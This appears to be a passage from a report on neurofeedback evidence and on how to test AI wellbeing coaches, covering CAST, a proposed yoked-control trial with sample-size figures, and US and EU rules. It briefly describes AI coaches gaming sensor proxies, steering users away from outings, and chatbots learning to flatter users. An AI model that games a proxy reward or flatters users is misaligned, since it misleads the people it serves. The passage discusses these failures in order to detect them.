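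Some of Bose's background claims are wrong. ADHD neurofeedback usually trains people to reduce theta relative to beta, as *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD* confirms, but Bose describes it as increasing theta. A device built to that description would reward the pattern that clinicians are trying to reduce. Bose cites Ros and colleagues (2020) for the claim that such training produces genuine changes in attention, but that paper is a checklist for designing and reporting neurofeedback studies, not a test of whether neurofeedback works. Bose also says that no evaluation framework for clinical neurofeedback makes unassisted function the main outcome. However, the main outcome in the trial by Arnold and colleagues was inattention as rated by parents and teachers, who were not judging the child's performance on the device.

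The second criterion may not prevent the shortcut either. If the cue is even slightly annoying, silence becomes the reward, and a user can learn to produce whatever muscle tension or drowsiness keeps the detector quiet. The fourth criterion is the most valuable, but ten weeks of meditation might make people quicker to notice distraction even without a device, so the test needs a comparison group. Bose recommends sham controls elsewhere in the paper.

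Bose's most useful addition is that a person who suppresses their feelings may have sensor readings as calm as those of a person at peace, so a device that rewards calm could teach suppression. Bose supports this with research on intensive meditation, not a device trial. If this is right, the sixth prediction applies to feelings as well as activities, because a user might still go to the dinner but learn to hold back their enjoyment of it.

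### A heart drug that improved the signal and killed patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a biomarker can mislead. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The trial enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. It then took the patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and compared the drugs with a placebo in that group.

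NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Counting extra heartbeats would not have shown this harm, so a doctor who judged the drugs that way would have kept prescribing them.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely mechanism. Flecainide slows the electrical signals that spread through heart muscle. Where the muscle is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The drug could therefore remove a warning sign while making the heart more vulnerable to the event it warned of. Karakasis and colleagues also caution against applying the result to everyone with heart disease, since most of the patients had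 very recently had a heart attack. Flecainide is still useful for some other rhythm problems.

Neurofeedback studies mostly show no comparable harm. In the large ADHD trial, side effects were spread evenly between real and sham feedback, and Wang and colleagues reported no serious side effects. The clearest exception is the worsening tremor in Parkinson's patients.

A brain-scanner trial of 88 boys with ADHD provides a weaker one. The boys tried to raise activity in a region at the front of the brain that helps with self-control. Their ADHD symptoms improved about equally with real and sham feedback, but just after training, irritability had fallen more in the sham group. That difference was gone six months later and may have been chance, since the trial measured so many outcomes. *Effects of fMRI neurofeedback of right inferior frontal cortex* reports that very few boys given real feedback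 learned to control the signal.

That low rate of learning is one reason the safety record is only weakly reassuring. CAST tested drugs that reliably suppressed their target signal, whereas neurofeedback often barely changes its target, so neurofeedback may be safe partly because its effect is weak. The trials are also small. If none of 26 children has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. An optimizer that applies current to a nerve, or influences what someone does all day, could change a signal much more than a child can through neurofeedback.

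### How AI could do worse

The students in Warsaw had eight half-hour sessions, a total of four hours, to find a shortcut by chance. An agent that makes one choice a minute for 16 hours a day makes about 350,000 choices a year, and a company can pool what it learns from all its users.

A language model also has far more options than a neurofeedback trainee, who can change only their own thoughts, muscles and breathing. It can produce any sentence, including a well-timed reason for the user to stay at home. This makes both shortcuts and steering more likely than the neurofeedback trials could reveal.

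A watch could nudge its wearer every evening for years, which would give small effects time to add up. The children in the large ADHD trial had at most 38 sessions, so if the training had slightly discouraged them from doing something worthwhile, the discouragement would have been brief.

There is usually no trainer present either. A trainer can notice that a child is clenching their jaw, or tell a parent that something looks wrong. The Warsaw experiment showed that this safeguard is imperfect, but a person alone with an app has even less protection.

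### How AI could do better

An AI system can combine many measurements, such as movement, sleep, location and the calendar, to tell whether a raised heart rate came from climbing stairs or from an argument. How much this helps depends on whether the measurements have different errors. Suppose ten signals each have a correlation of 0.3 with wellbeing. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the ten has a correlation of about 0.71 with wellbeing. If the signals mostly repeat one another, with correlations of 0.8 between them, the average's correlation is only about 0.33. Heart rate, HRV and a stress score all come largely from the same pulse, so averaging them is closer to the second case.

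The bigger advantage of an AI system is that it can ask the user questions. The aeroplane game could not find out that a child had a headache, or that upper alpha was unrelated to the child's problems at school. A chatbot can ask Anna whether dinner was worth the bad recovery score, and stop treating the score as a problem if she says it was. It can also vary its suggestions at random and find out which ones precede good weeks for her, instead of assuming that a link found in other people applies to her.

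Her answers can mislead too. If the developer trains the system to get good answers, it may learn to flatter her or to ask at favourable moments, much as chatbots trained on approval learned to please users. People also can't report everything that matters to them. Software that relied only on the insomnia patients' reports would have missed the hour a night that many of them still spent awake.

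## Trials and rules that would catch these failures

One trial of about 900 people could test all six predictions. Neither US nor EU law requires a company to run such a trial before selling a wellbeing app if the company makes no medical claims for it.

### A trial of a wellbeing coach

Suppose an app linked to a watch sends one suggestion every evening. It picks from a list of 40, such as a walk, a breathing exercise, a call to a friend or an early night, and learns from the wearer's HRV and stress score which ones to send. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups for six months:

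- In the adaptive group, the coach chooses Anna's suggestions from her own signals.
- In the yoked group, Ben gets whatever the coach chose for Anna that evening.
- In the fixed-advice group, people get suggestions from a schedule that a psychologist wrote in advance, with plenty of exercise, regular sleep and time with friends.
- In the no-coach group, people wear a sensor without a display and get the coach when the trial is over.

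The first three groups use the same app and get the same number of messages. The messages never mention the day's readings, because Ben would notice if the coach congratulated him on a walk he hadn't taken.

If Anna's group ends up no better off than Ben's, basing suggestions on people's own bodies added no noticeable benefit. But Ben's suggestions still reflect what the coach learned from Anna. If it learned from her watch that walks help, and walks help most people, Ben will benefit too. The yoked group therefore tests only the coach's personalization.

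A buyer also wants to know whether the coach works better than a good list of advice, which costs almost nothing, and only a comparison with the fixed-advice group can show that. The equivalent control in neurofeedback is mental rehearsal, in which people use the recommended strategy without feedback. Sorger and colleagues consider it the only way to find out whether the strategy would have worked by itself, but only 17 of the 99 brain-scanner studies in a review they cite included it.

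Yoking can also miss changes that affect both groups. If the coach learns to keep Anna at home, it will keep Ben at home too, and the two groups will go out equally rarely. Comparing them with the no-coach group would reveal the change.

| Part of the trial | Prediction it tests | Result that would support the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yoked group | A sham would match the gains | Ben's group improves about as much as Anna's |
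| Extra sensors that the coach can't read | The coach finds shortcuts | Most of the rise in HRV disappears after researchers account for breathing, posture and activity |
| An outcome that the coach never sees | The signal moves without benefit | HRV rises more in Anna's group than in Ben's, but her group is no better off |
| Hiding the daily score from half of each coached group | Scores change how people feel | After a bad score, people who saw it feel worse than people whose equally bad score stayed hidden |
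| Two months without the app | People come to rely on the device | People who stop lose most of their gains, or end up worse off than the no-coach group |
| A diary of evenings out, exercise and trips | The coach steers people away from arousing activities | Anna's and Ben's groups go out less than the no-coach group |

The main outcome could be an interview about the past month, conducted by someone who doesn't know which group each participant is in. The researchers would withhold the answers from both the coach and the company until the trial ended. OpenAI's user trial of its flattering update lacked this separation.

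For one week a month, participants would also wear a chest belt to record breathing and sensors for posture and muscle tension. The researchers could also measure everyone's HRV at the same breathing pace, which would remove the easiest shortcut, changing HRV through breathing.

To check the blinding, the researchers would ask people after two weeks, and again at the end, which group they thought they were in and how sure they were. The early answer is more useful because, by the end, people who feel better may guess for that reason alone that they had the real coach.

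After six months, a random half of each coached group would lose the app for two months, which would show whether the benefit ends when people stop using it. The no-coach group would not get the app until those two months were over. This part of the trial would also meet Bose's demand that devices be judged by what people can do without them.

### How many people it needs

Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed is:

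people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

| People per group | Difference the trial would detect 80% of the time | How far chance could shift the result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | ±0.62 |
| 64 | 0.5 | ±0.35 |
| 175 | 0.3 | ±0.21 |
| 393 | 0.2 | ±0.14 |

*In standard deviations. The last column gives half the width of a 95% confidence interval.*

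The first prediction would fail if the real coach beat the sham by 0.3. To detect that difference, the trial needs about 175 people per group, or 700 in all, which means recruiting about 875 if a fifth drop out. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require recruiting nearly 2,000, which is still few for a company with a million users. The test without the app splits a group of 175 in half, so it can only detect a difference of about 0.42 or more.

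Small trials can't rule out modest benefits or harms. If the true benefit is 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 20 people per group will miss it about nine times in ten. Even if a trial with 64 people per group finds no difference at all, the true effect could still be a benefit or harm of a third of a standard deviation.

A small trial that finds a benefit will usually overestimate it. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, which is three times the true benefit in this example. Someone who plans the next trial around that figure will recruit far too few people.

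Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If none of the 175 people in Anna's group is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%, or 17,000 people in a million users.

### A checklist that leaves some checks optional

Neurofeedback researchers have already agreed on much of what a good trial should report. *Consensus on the reporting and experimental design of clinical and cognitive-behavioural neurofeedback* (Ros, Enriquez-Geppert and colleagues, 2020) sets out a checklist called CRED-nf. Its more than 80 authors include Lubar and Hirshberg, who helped design the large ADHD trial, and Schabus and Thibault, who had argued that the benefits were mostly placebo. Three of the authors wrote the first outline as an "adversarial collaboration" between people who disagree.

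The checklist has 23 items, of which 15 are essential and eight are encouraged, by the count in *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback*. Among other things, researchers must:

- justify the number of participants or call the study a pilot
- include a control group, and keep both participants and staff blind where the design allows
- report how the software dealt with artefacts
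- report whether people learned to change the signal
- compare the real group directly with the control group, not just each group with its own starting point
- decide in advance how much improvement would matter to a patient
- test whether people who changed the signal more also improved more.

Ros and colleagues also advise against choosing the number of participants solely from published results, because journals tend to publish the larger effects. But one of their model examples comes close to doing this. The plan for the German ADHD trial, *Neurofeedback in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, based its expected difference of about 0.55 on an earlier pilot and set the sample at 72 children per group for 90% power. The estimate was fairly accurate, since parents later reported a difference of 0.57, or 0.40 on the stricter count.

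Several checks that bear directly on the predictions are encouraged but not essential, including asking whether the blinding held, comparing artefacts between the groups and testing people without feedback. A team could meet every essential item and still overlook muscle tension like that of the Warsaw students.

Many studies don't even meet all the essential items on the checklist. In the near-infrared review, which covers neurofeedback that measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull, studies met an average of 63% of the essential items and 10% of the encouraged ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* examined nine randomized trials in post-traumatic stress disorder, and the three with the largest effects had followed the checklist least. These trials also used passive control groups, which alone could explain the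 large effects.

A version for wellbeing software would need extra items, most importantly the exact reward, the list of actions the software could take and a record of how its choices changed over time.

### Objections to sham groups

Critics of sham controls object that people can tell the feedback is fake. According to the German trial's plan, researchers once tried a double-blind sham in people with epilepsy, but both the patients and the trainer detected the sham sessions and refused to go on. In some other earlier trials, up to 80% of people given real neurofeedback guessed that they had the placebo, probably because controlling a brain signal feels impossible at first. The German team therefore gave its control group real feedback from a shoulder muscle.

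Sorger and colleagues reply that in many studies people did not notice the sham feedback, though many other studies never reported whether they did. People are also less likely to notice when feedback comes as an occasional summary than when it changes every couple of seconds. The coach makes only one suggestion a day, so a sham version should be harder to notice. It would be easier to notice if the coach also held conversations, for example if Ben said he was exhausted and it recommended a run. The language model could word each suggestion to suit the conversation in every group, as long as it did not influence which suggestion was sent.

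Sorger and colleagues cite evidence that a treatment can beat a convincing control, which some people doubt. In adults with depression, learning to regulate the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, improved symptoms, but learning to regulate a region unrelated to mood did not. Both groups got real feedback from their own brains, so there was no fake feedback for either group to detect.

The ethical objection that a sham withholds a working treatment has little force while nobody knows whether the treatment works, and researchers can offer it to everyone afterwards. Deciding what to tell participants in advance is harder. Participants who know about the sham may look for signs of it and lose faith in the real treatment, but hiding it means deceiving them. Sorger and colleagues describe a compromise in which researchers tell participants that one of two conditions should not help,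 but not how the two differ.

A yoked coach could also harm Ben by giving him advice that suits Anna, such as going for a hard run when he has a fever. Every suggestion in every group should therefore have to pass the same safety rules, and participants should be free to ignore any suggestion.

### Randomizing every suggestion

An eight-month trial is awkward for an app that changes every few weeks. A micro-randomized trial randomizes each decision instead of each person. Every evening, the app randomly either sends Anna a suggestion or sends nothing. The researchers then compare the days that follow a suggestion with the days that don't. A hundred users over 60 evenings would provide 6,000 decisions, enough to detect much smaller short-term effects than a trial with two groups of 50 people.

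In HeartSteps, a trial that Predrag Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019, an app randomized up to five times a day for six weeks whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion to be more active. Suggestions to walk raised step counts in the next half hour by about 24%, but the effect of suggestions faded over that time.

Micro-randomized trials suit systems already in daily use because everyone gets the real coach, so researchers don't need a sham version. They can also show when a suggestion stops working. But they mostly measure what happens in the next few hours, and that outcome is often a proxy. Judged by the next hour's stress score, slow breathing would again look best. Yesterday's suggestion can also affect today's results, which blurs the comparison. These trials can help improve a coach, but the longer trial is still needed to show whether people are better off after six months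 or have come to depend on the app.

### United States: no proof needed for "manages stress"

In the United States, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not legally a medical device. Under *General Wellness* (2026), guidance updated on 6 January, the FDA does not intend to check whether other low-risk wellness products are devices or whether they follow the rules for devices. The policy covers products for relaxation, stress management, sleep and mental sharpness, as well as products claimed to improve the flow of "qi".

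A wearable that estimates HRV can qualify, and it may relate its readings to stress or recovery. The manufacturer must validate any values that mimic those used in medicine. That requirement probably doesn't cover a stress score from 0 to 100, since doctors have no such measure.

The guidance does not require evidence of benefit. The FDA states that a product's inclusion does not mean anyone has shown it to be safe or effective. In one FDA example, a company may advertise that software for tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. The link between the lifestyle and the condition must be generally accepted, but nobody has to show that the software changes anyone's lifestyle. Separate laws still forbid deceptive advertising.

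The policy excludes products that could be dangerous without specific controls. One of the FDA's examples is a device that stimulates the nervous system to improve memory, so a device that sends current through the ear to reduce stress probably wouldn't qualify either.

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, objected to a feature of WHOOP's fitness band that estimated the wearer's blood pressure every day. The agency argued that blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease, whatever disclaimers the company adds, and that a falsely low reading could delay treatment. It told WHOOP that the feature needed authorization, which would have required the company to submit evidence. The letter also cites an article in which WHOOP admitted that little is known about how blood pressure affects sleep or performance.

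WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The new guidance then allowed wellness wearables to show blood pressure if the values were validated. In its *Closeout Letter* (17 June 2026), the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against the modified feature. This gives companies a reason to check that blood pressure readings are accurate, but not to find out whether seeing them helps the wearer.

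### European Union: bans on some manipulation and emotion reading

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

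A chatbot that talked susceptible users into taking drugs might meet that description. A coach that made Anna slightly less likely to go out to dinner almost certainly would not, because no single evening at home does significant harm. The ban does not require evidence of benefit, so a company can sell a useless coach. A regulator who wants to stop a manipulative one has to show that it does harm.

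Another ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 44* of the Act justifies this partly on the grounds that such systems have limited reliability, are not specific enough and don't generalise well. The same complaints apply to stress scores. Lawmakers were also concerned about the imbalance of power, since an employee can't easily refuse a sensor their boss wants them to wear.

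It is less clear whether a stress score counts as inferring an emotion. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, lists sadness, anger and excitement as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. An employer could argue that a score based on heart rate describes only the body, but the argument would be weak if the employer used the score to find out who felt stressed. The European Commission also says in its non-binding guidelines that general monitoring of stress at work does not count as a medical or safety reason.

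This ban prevents an employer from using a prohibited system regardless of any evidence that it helps. Anna may still use a similar system at home, even if it doesn't help her.

The Act classes emotion recognition that remains legal as high-risk, which brings duties such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. An accurate reading of Anna's mood would still not show that the coach improves it. These duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the delay and also added prohibitions, which cover child abuse material and sexual images made without consent but not wellbeing software.

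Organizations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. According to the law firm COBALT, the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the other delays. About a year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

### UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology

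UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and require explicit consent, and advises against using neurotechnology on children for anything other than treatment. The recommendation does not bind companies, so it cannot oblige a headband maker to show that its product works unless a government turns it into law.

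A government that wanted evidence of benefit could begin with a narrow rule requiring any company that advertises a coach as personalized to publish a comparison with a yoked version. Software companies already have the users and can randomize them cheaply, and buyers would learn whether the personalization they pay extra for has any effect.
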